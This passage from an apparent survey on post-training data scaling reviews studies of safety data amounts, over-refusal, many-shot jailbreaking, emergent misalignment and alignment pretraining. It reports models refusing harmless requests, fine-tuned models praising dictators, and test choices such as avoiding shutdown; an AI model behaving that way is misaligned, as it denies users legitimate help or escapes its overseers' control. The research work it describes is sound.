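| MATH | 14.0 to 31.5 | 17.5 | 33.1 to 53.7 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.9 to 12.4 | 3.5 | 17.3 to 26.3 | 9.0 |
| MMLU | 61.8 to 62.1 | 0.3 | 76.0 to 79.4 | 3.4 |
| Average of all tests | 48.3 to 60.1 | 11.8 | 63.6 to 72.6 | 9.0 |

The smaller model gained more on average. The difference was largest in coding and school mathematics, where the 70B model had already scored above 80 and had little room to improve. The 70B model gained more on competition mathematics and open-ended chat, where both models started low. A developer could therefore conclude either that large models need less data, by looking only at GSM8K, or that they make better use of it, by looking only at AlpacaEval 2.

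The 70B average also comes from the best of three runs with different random seeds. The lowest run had an average gain of 6.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the best.

Increasing the size of Tülu 3 from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters helped some skills more than others. After SFT, the 405B model scored 63.4 on MATH, ten points above the 70B model, but its IFEval score of 82.4 was almost the same as the 70B model's 82.1.

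The pattern was different for preference data, where training on the final Tülu 3 comparisons beat training on UltraFeedback by 3.3 points at 70B but only 1.8 at 8B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the gap was wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training. A model that already writes better answers than both in a pair may learn little from being shown which one is preferred.

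This would fit Meta's experience with larger models. Meta found that Llama 3 405B did not improve when trained on code it had generated, and it removed 95 per cent of the demonstrations for Llama 4 Behemoth. On this view, weak examples are less useful to a larger model, while good ones keep their value. The Tülu result supports this only weakly, because the 70B model also learned from about 63,000 more comparisons than the 8B model, and the two sets of comparisons came from somewhat different sources.

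### Instruction-like text in pretraining

All these comparisons treat the base model as the point where assistant training begins. That was roughly true of early models, but newer ones may have been trained on many demonstrations before post-training starts. For example, OLMo 2's mid-training data included language tasks written as instructions. Such models are still commonly called base models. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of base models, applies the term to any model without post-training and treats mid-training as part of pretraining.

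Companies rarely disclose how much instruction data they include in pretraining, or what it does. Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, is an exception. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two base models with 1.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 2.8 trillion tokens. They filtered out all instruction-like text for one model, called Pure, and added instruction data during the last 400 billion tokens for the other.

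| Test | Without instruction data | With instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| HumanEval | 12.2 | 18.9 |

With instruction data, the model's average over six general tests rose from 50.6 to 64.9. Its GSM8K score rose from below that of Llama 2 7B (16.8) to nearly that of Llama 2 13B (29.9). The two Bilibili models, this one and Pure, which had no instruction data, are the same size, so a study that compared them by size alone would treat them as identical. Li and colleagues describe the effect as inflating benchmark scores, since a model may do better by learning how test questions work. They built their chat assistant only from the version with instruction data, so it is unclear how much of the gap the same demonstrations would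 have closed for Pure.

Instruction-like text in pretraining could make later demonstrations less useful, because the model would already have learned what they teach, or it could make them more useful. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-Tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin et al., 2024) accounts for this prior learning by including a "pre-learned data size" in its scaling law. The paper also reports an early phase of fine-tuning, before the power law begins, that the ordinary scaling law does not capture.

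A simplified formula shows why small experiments can underestimate the value of more demonstrations. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to (D₀ + D)^−0.15, where D is the number of demonstrations in the dataset and D₀ is the number that pretraining was worth. If D₀ is 1,000, the first thousand demonstrations remove about 10 per cent of that loss. If D₀ is 100,000, they remove about 0.15 per cent, and the model seems to be saturated already. Yet a million demonstrations would remove 30 per cent of the second model's loss above the floor, an improvement that an experiment with only a few thousand examples would not reveal.

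*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), which combined many base models with many datasets, reports larger gains when the training text was already predictable to the base model. Predictability correlated with the gains more strongly than did the similarity between the training data and the test. If instruction-like pretraining makes demonstrations more predictable, it could prepare a model to learn from them. But predictable text may also just be cleaner, so the correlation does not show that predictability itself causes the gains.

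Few experiments follow a change in pretraining through to the finished assistant. *DAiSy* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that pretraining on text resembling benchmarks may limit the later benefit of post-training. To check whether its own method of selecting pretraining text has this effect, it fine-tuned 720-million-parameter models on the Tülu 3 demonstrations for up to five passes. With questions in chat format, models pretrained on the selected text stayed 2.0 to 4.8 per cent ahead of those pretrained on uniformly sampled text. The advantage lasted through nearly a million demonstrations, at least in a very small model on seven reasoning tests. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that an earlier study of instruction pretraining also found an advantage after instruction tuning but did not test whether it lasts through heavy training on reasoning and reinforcement learning.

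Some newer base models still do not behave like assistants. In *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter base model from Mistral's Ministral 3 family treats an instruction as text to continue, as older base models did. A base model's release date alone therefore does not show how many demonstrations it has in effect already seen.

The baseline for any curve of returns changes from one generation of base models to the next. Comparing sizes is reasonably fair within one family, where models usually share much of their pretraining text, but not across generations. On the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted, Llama 3 8B scores 47 per cent in mathematics after 1,000 examples, while the larger but older Llama 2 13B scores 27 per cent. The newer model had learned more before the first example, but the scores don't show whether it learned this from ordinary text or from worked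 problems and chatbot answers.

The distinction between pretraining data and demonstration data may become even harder to draw. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts ordinary pretraining documents into instructions with answers, about three per document, and pretrains models on these pairs instead of the original text. Its larger dataset has about 300 billion tokens, 400,000 times as many as LIMA's thousand demonstrations contain.

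## How much data refusal and safety behaviour needs

Only 13 of LIMA's thousand demonstrations involved refusing a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and found 80 per cent of its answers safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA answered only six of those safely, compared with 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit.

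Only ten of the prompts were malicious, so the true rate could be anywhere from about three to nine in ten. The LIMA paper reports no results for a version trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear how much of the model's caution came from them.

### Adding a few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca. The safety prompts came from a dataset in which hired workers had tried to get harmful answers out of an Anthropic model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new answers to them, most of which were refusals. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mix, and the results were similar for all three.

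Without safety examples in its training mix, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Its answers began to get less harmful with 100 safety examples, and were substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000. The 500 examples made up 2.4 per cent of the mix. The model's win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2 per cent without safety data, 34.2 per cent with 500 examples and 33.0 per cent with 2,000, differences small enough to be noise.

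A model trained to predict harmfulness did most of the scoring, but it also rated many helpful answers to ordinary requests as harmful. The pattern held when the researchers retrained that model with 2,000 helpful examples. Two of the researchers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and found the safety-trained models safer.

The drawback of adding safety examples appeared on 50 harmless XSTest prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, for example "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were unsafe. The problem did not appear on AlpacaEval, probably because few of its prompts contain alarming words.

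Newer base models have the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20 per cent. Part-way through the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt had already reached about 10 per cent.

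### Llama 2's experiment with 100,000 safety samples

Meta tested much larger amounts while developing Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety samples, then fine-tuned the base model on each mix for two passes. Most of the answers in these samples were probably synthetic, since Meta's annotation programme had produced only 27,540 demonstrations in total.

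Meta's own reward models scored the six assistants. As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose substantially, and the most unsafe answers, which scored lowest, gradually became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta suggests this was because it already had enough helpfulness data.

The flat average is weak evidence that helpfulness did not suffer, because the test contained so few prompts that could trigger a mistaken refusal. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, a classifier found one false refusal at the lowest rate and eight at the highest. The published figures of 0.006% and 0.05% imply about 16,000 prompts. Even if each refusal lowered a prompt's score by 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, eight would reduce the average by only 0.0004.

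Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for the sweet called "Christmas crack". The false-refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15 to 27 per cent as the amount of safety data increased.

A table in the appendix to Meta's paper shows how answers to individual prompts changed, along with the reward models' scores for them. One user asks for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. Another asks the assistant to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice.

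| Safety samples | Roast, safety | Roast, helpfulness | Pizza, safety | Pizza, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 safety samples, the assistant still writes insulting jokes and adds a mild warning. With 25,000, it declines and offers gentler ones. In the pizza conversation, the assistant responds well in every row but the last, where it turns down the invitation and objects to the word "abomination". Meta chose these examples as illustrations, and each score is for a single answer. Still, they suggest that no one amount of data is right for every prompt, because one answer can become more cautious with much less safety data than it takes to make another go wrong.

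The safety scoring can also favour unnecessary refusals. The assistant's pointless refusal to go for pizza earned a higher safety score than the friendly acceptance it gave with 50,000 samples, so a rising safety average can partly reflect such refusals.

Meta had earlier found that demonstrations alone taught the basic behaviour quickly. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than those of the average annotator, so Meta switched entirely to RLHF. Meta describes safety as a "long-tail problem", in which the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases.

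### Removing safety data from Tülu 3

About 12 per cent of the Tülu 3 demonstrations concern safety and other requests that the assistant should not simply carry out. When Lambert and colleagues removed them all, the 8B model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its other scores changed by −1.9 to +1.1 points. The researchers call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it can be added or removed with little effect on other skills.

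General datasets often contain refusals, which may explain why the model scored as high as 74.7 with no dedicated safety data. Bianchi and colleagues found that Guanaco, an assistant trained on volunteers' conversations from Open Assistant, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for their Alpaca-trained model. The WildChat conversations in the Tülu 3 mix may have had a similar effect. However, when Lambert and colleagues removed only the WildChat data, the safety average rose to 95.2, so any refusals in it were not needed once the model had dedicated safety examples.

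Later training undid some of the gain. The safety average fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after the final reinforcement learning stage, even though the pool of DPO prompts included about 64,000 on safety. Training on a large safety dataset at one stage therefore does not guarantee that the finished assistant will behave as safely as it did after that stage.

### Rare requests

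A few hundred examples can improve average safety because many harmful requests resemble one another. An assistant that has learned to refuse to give instructions for burglary will probably refuse to give them for car theft too. Unusual requests make up only a small part of most tests, so the average reveals little about how a model handles them. If they account for 5 per cent of a test, a model can fail all of them and still score 95 per cent.

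A simple calculation shows why those requests need so much more data. The table gives the chance that a random sample of safety prompts contains at least one example of a given kind of request.

| Share of harmful requests | 13 examples | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
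| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 39% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 18% | almost 100% |

These figures overstate the need for data, since a model can often, though not always, apply what it has learned to requests it has never seen. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Similarly, a model with no safety data would disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but write an argument for it when instructed to.

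While training Llama 3, Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so it collected separate data for each language. It also needed examples to counter many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with harmful requests and compliant answers to encourage the model to continue the pattern. Adding demonstrations of safe behaviour in such prompts greatly reduced the problem, even with 256 harmful exchanges, and had little effect on false refusals.

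Developers can find rare cases more efficiently by searching for them than by collecting prompts at random. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might cause unsafe answers, using methods such as role play, false premises and misspelling. For Llama 3, Meta also used programs to alter existing prompts and create new attacks. Meta concluded from its experiments that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity, but it gives neither the number of examples nor the results.

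### Harmless requests that look harmful

More refusals alone cannot teach a model when to answer. Suppose every training prompt that contains "kill" asks for help with violence, and every answer is a refusal. A model can fit these data perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears, and adding more of the same data only reinforces this behaviour. Training penalises the shortcut only if the data also include requests such as "How can I kill weeds?" with helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that their data had too few examples of this kind.

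*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains this more generally. Training on one prompt changes a model's answers to other prompts that have a similar effect on its parameters, so teaching it to refuse a harmful prompt makes it more likely to refuse harmless prompts with a similar effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also cites evidence that safety failures often occur because models overgeneralise from a prompt's words or meaning rather than responding to real harmful intent.

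On this account, a few well-chosen harmless examples should help more than many ordinary ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tests this by identifying the features of harmful training prompts that lead to refusals and writing 248 harmless prompts with the same features. Safety training with these examples gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness than training with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. Models trained with the Alpaca examples still refused many harmless requests.

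The larger recipes also include such pairs of similar requests. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting prompts helped prevent excessive refusals in Tülu 3. For Llama 3, Meta collected adversarial prompts and borderline ones, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. It used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in the most difficult risk areas. Meta tracked both the share of answers that broke its safety policy and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

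Preference data can also teach models to refuse too broadly. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train existing assistants on up to 100,000 safety comparisons. It warns that models may overfit because the preferred answers are all refusals. The refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed fairly stable for most models, but for Llama 3.1 70B it rose sharply after 2,000 comparisons and passed 20 per cent near 4,000. General performance also began to decline once models had trained on about 10,000 comparisons or more.

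### The effect of model size

A larger model may need a smaller share of safety data because it is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In Meta's Llama 3 experiments, the 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. Keeping both unsafe answers and false refusals low was also harder in the smaller model. Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes in both SFT and DPO, but it does not publish the proportions.

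*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also reports that a larger model resisted more harmful prompts after safety training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model resisted more than 75 per cent of them, and the 7B version more than 90 per cent. With plenty of data, however, the gap between sizes may be small. After training on the full Tülu 3 mix, the 8B model had a safety average of 93.1 and the 70B model 94.4.

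The sharp rise in refusals from Llama 3.1 70B seems to contradict Meta's finding that larger models strike a better balance. But that model was already a finished assistant and the safest one in the DPO study. It may have had little left to learn about refusing harmful requests, so further training mostly made it refuse harmless ones. Meta's experiments also included borderline prompts, which would have counteracted this effect.

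The base model's pretraining data may also affect how many safety examples it needs. Meta did not aggressively filter toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data, partly because it had observed that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. One possible reason is that a model must be able to recognise hate speech before it can learn to refuse to write it. Meta does not report how many fewer examples were needed.

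### Written policies and reasons for refusing

Developers can write a rule down instead of leaving a model to infer it from thousands of refusals. Meta did this for Llama 2 using context distillation. It placed an instruction to be safe before each adversarial prompt, collected the model's answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Instructions tailored to the type of risk, with a template for the answer, worked better than general ones. But the method sometimes made good answers vague or turned them into false refusals, so Meta kept a new answer only when its safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

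Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to models that reason before they answer. A model receives a written safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies to a request. Developers then use this reasoning as training data. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the trained model is meant to identify and apply the relevant rules itself, because including a full policy in every prompt is slow and the model may miss part of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method, which combines SFT and reinforcement learning, outperformed earlier methods.

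*STAR-1* (2025) uses this approach to build a set of only 1,000 examples. It divides harmful requests into eight categories and writes a policy for each, with an objective and rules for responding. A reasoning model then uses the relevant policy to work through each request and write an answer. As with LIMA, the final set came from a much larger pool, in this case about 41,000 candidates.

Part of the benefit may come from simply giving a reason, even without a detailed policy. The 2025 survey also describes an experiment in which simple reasoning produced safety comparable to that from more elaborate reasoning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on safety answers that contain only a refusal statement, only an explanation, or both. Models trained on explanations alone had the fewest false refusals with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. An explanation has to refer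 to the particular harm, which may make it harder to apply to a harmless request than a stock phrase that fits any prompt, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Other researchers train models to reason about harmless requests as well. *FalseReject* (2025) provides structured reasoning for prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, and fine-tunes base models on a mix with 10 per cent safety data, close to the share in Tülu 3. How well such reasoning works on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading prompts remains an important open question, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026).

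## What scaling curves show about the depth of alignment

An assistant that refuses harmful requests after a few hundred examples may have learned little more than a stock phrase, or the training may have changed how it answers on every subject. Its refusal rate could be the same either way. The difference is often put as a question about how "deep" alignment goes, but the word has at least three senses:

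- *Amount* is how much a base model has to learn to become an assistant, in examples or in bits.
- *Breadth* is how far the change reaches beyond the kinds of prompt in the training data.
- *Persistence* is how well the change survives later training on something else.

The amount of data used to change an assistant's behaviour, the share of its answers that change, and how long the change lasts can vary independently. An instruction to talk like a pirate takes a few dozen bytes and changes nearly every answer, but it stops working once someone deletes it. Fine-tuning on 50,000 product codes takes far more data but may change only the answers about those products. A scaling curve plots a score against the quantity of data, so on its own it doesn't show how broad or lasting a change is.

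### Two arguments about a thin layer

The thin-layer argument, which underlies the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, has two premises:

1. About a thousand demonstrations are enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.
2. So few examples can only bring out what the base model already contained.

Its conclusion is that alignment is a thin layer on top of pretraining. The continued-gains argument starts from the larger datasets and reaches the opposite conclusion:

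1. If alignment were a thin layer, its returns would run out after a few thousand examples.
2. Assistants keep improving with hundreds of thousands or even millions of examples.

All four premises are about amount, or can be read that way. But "thin" also suggests that good behaviour holds in few situations or is easily removed, and the number of training examples is not evidence for either. Raghavendra and colleagues separate the hypothesis into claims about where knowledge comes from, what post-training teaches, and how many examples it takes before performance stops improving. Their curves directly test the last claim, but the other two need different evidence, such as their counts of reasoning errors.

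### A wide change from a few thousand examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley's team, and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

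Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A mixed set of 6,000 health answers had this effect when a quarter of them were subtly wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had the same effect, even though each answer received only a single score, which carries far less information than a written demonstration.

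These results show that a small dataset can cause a large change in behaviour, but how broadly the change spreads varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training domain. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

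The results at both extremes, Ministral and Qwen3.8, may be misleading. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost capability. The adapters used for fine-tuning left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain why the model hardly changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

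### Characters the model already knows

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment supports the thin-layer argument's claim that a few examples bring out something already in the model. To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. One feature responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and it became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misaligned behaviour.

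The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give wrong advice, so training on wrong advice strengthens them, and the model then answers questions on every subject as they would. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

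Nadaf tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. Blocking those differences throughout the later fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have interfered with learning more generally. The model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining created the characters.

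Another of Nadaf's results fits the explanation less well. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the same code presented as teaching material. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model. Both the training data and the starting point matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

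If the explanation is broadly right, a small amount of post-training can have very broad effects, because selecting a character takes little data but the character affects every answer. The same could be true of good behaviour. LIMA's thousand demonstrations all had a similar helpful tone, and they may have selected a helpful character that the model then played on subjects absent from the training set.

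The effect may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, although the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They tested only one model, but their result makes it harder to know how much of the quick recovery in other experiments comes from the content of the good examples.

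### Why continued gains need not mean deeper values

There is strong evidence that scores in mathematics and coding, and the number of tasks an assistant can handle, keep rising with more data. This counts against the view that alignment is a thin layer if "alignment" includes everything that makes an assistant useful, since there is then clearly a lot to learn. But a rising mathematics score is nearly irrelevant if "alignment" means values such as honesty and concern for other people. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the total number of demonstrations more than doubled while the safety set stayed about the same size.

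Even a curve that measures only safety could rise because larger datasets cover more of the rare requests. A system could learn to handle each of these requests separately without learning any general principle.

The shape of the curve does not show how deep the alignment goes either, because even a lookup table can produce a power law. Suppose nothing a system learns about one kind of request carries over to other kinds, so it handles a request correctly only if its training data included one of the same kind. Suppose also that the kth most common kind of request has a share proportional to 1/k², which makes the most common kind four times as frequent as the second. The expected share of new requests that the system gets wrong is then about 0.69/√D, a power law in the number of training examples, D.

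| Training examples | Requests of a kind never seen |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

A system can improve smoothly up to a million examples and beyond without generalising at all. A model that had learned general principles might also follow a power law, so we can't tell the two apart from the curve. A flat curve might mean either that the model has learned a disposition that applies everywhere or that the test contains only easy cases.

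### Post-training as elicitation

The elicitation view tries to explain continued gains while holding that most abilities come from pretraining. Lambert, the lead author of *Tülu 3*, sets it out in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, which the team makes much faster over a season while the chassis and engine stay much the same. In his account, post-training similarly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small Allen Institute assistant whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions with most of its pretraining unchanged.

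Lambert still thinks the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the wrong lesson to draw. He argues that bringing out an ability can take a lot of work and greatly change what a model can do, so it isn't superficial. His point weakens the continued-gains argument's assumption that returns would soon run out if the model already had the abilities.

The main objection is that large datasets teach new skills. Lambert himself gives the example of OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset where scores kept improving as the number of training examples grew to 14.3 million. He replies that most of the improvement came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can raise scores much further than millions of demonstrations. This is good evidence that the demonstrations were an inefficient way to reach the higher score, but weaker evidence that the model already had the skill, since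 reinforcement learning can also build new skills by combining old ones.

Lambert acknowledges that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. Without an independent test of what a base model contains, almost any success in post-training could count as elicitation. He also counts mid-training as a method of elicitation, though it can add knowledge as well as bring it out.

### The shortest program that does the job

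Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a more precise way to measure what a base model lacks. For a task T and a target score δ, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model with parameters θ without counting the model towards its length. Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language. The researchers' version of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. They set no cut-off for "short" or for a good score, and instead plot how the best score rises with program length.

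No general method can find the shortest program, so they built several kinds of program and measured their lengths. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others store adapter weights. The model compresses the text, so a passage it predicts well takes up few bits. The length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding a good program. Every result is an upper limit on complexity because a shorter program may exist.

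The base models were SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. None of them scored above 29.6 per cent on GSM8K unaided. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

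These figures can support both arguments about a thin layer. A program of half a kilobyte gets the 32B model most of the way to its best result, but the next six points require a program nearly 280 times as long. The task therefore looks superficial if we ask how much information a good result requires, but perhaps not if we ask about the best result.

The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, increasing the program length beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because post-training had already put the necessary information into the parameters. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K, which may explain part of the change.

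The SmolLM3 results are harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training only brings out what is already in the pretrained model. The best program for the pretrained model reached 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, and its score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. The post-trained model reached 82.8 per cent. A better program might close this gap, but none of those tested did.

The main tasks were mathematics, translation and following checkable instructions, so the results do not show how many bits it takes to make a model honest or safe. The length of a program also does not indicate how broad its effects are, as the pirate instruction shows.

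### How much information 1.4 million labels carry

The same approach gives an upper limit on the information in Meta's preference labels. Llama 2's annotators made 1,418,091 choices between two answers. At no more than one bit each, the labels carry at most about 177 kilobytes, only slightly more than the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 per cent.

Including the four strengths of preference gives each label eight possible values, which raises the limit to three bits per label, or 532 kilobytes in total. Disagreement reduces the amount of useful information. If each binary label has an independent 84 per cent chance of matching the majority view, it carries about 0.37 bits about that view, and the total for binary labels falls to around 65 kilobytes.

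Demonstrations carry much more information per example than binary preference labels. If a base model could compress LIMA's roughly 750,000 tokens to two bits each, they would take up about 188 kilobytes, slightly more than the maximum information in all of Llama 2's binary labels. Yet on a graph plotted by number of examples, the two datasets would be more than a thousandfold apart.

However, the labels are useless without the prompts and answers they refer to. The prompts show what people ask for, and the answers determine which differences a label rewards. A 50-token prompt at two bits per token would take up 100 bits, a hundred times as much as its binary label. The prompts for all the comparisons would take up about 18 megabytes.

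Answers written by people or by other models would add even more. But many of Meta's answers came from the assistant in training. A program that already had the model, the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling could in principle generate those answers again, so they would add almost nothing to its length. By this measure, the new information in on-policy preference data comes mainly from the prompts and the judgements.

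A few bits can still have a large effect. A single bit is enough to choose between two assistants with completely different values, if both already exist. The 177-kilobyte limit therefore applies only to the information the binary labels add, and does not limit how far the resulting behaviour extends or how long it lasts.

### Whether earlier training lasts

To test persistence, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they change a model at one stage and measure it after another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The test questions offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as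 avoiding shutdown. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

All the models then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million demonstrations and 270,000 comparisons, but they still behaved differently afterwards. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, and the ordinary model 34 per cent.

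This result also illustrates the problem of coverage. The post-training data included about 150,000 safety demonstrations, but Tice and colleagues note that these mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. Training on misuse evidently did not improve behaviour on the test enough to close the gap.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much weaker effects in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers added about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents after pretraining. One version received the documents about well-behaved AI, another the documents about misbehaving AI, and a third neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety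 training.

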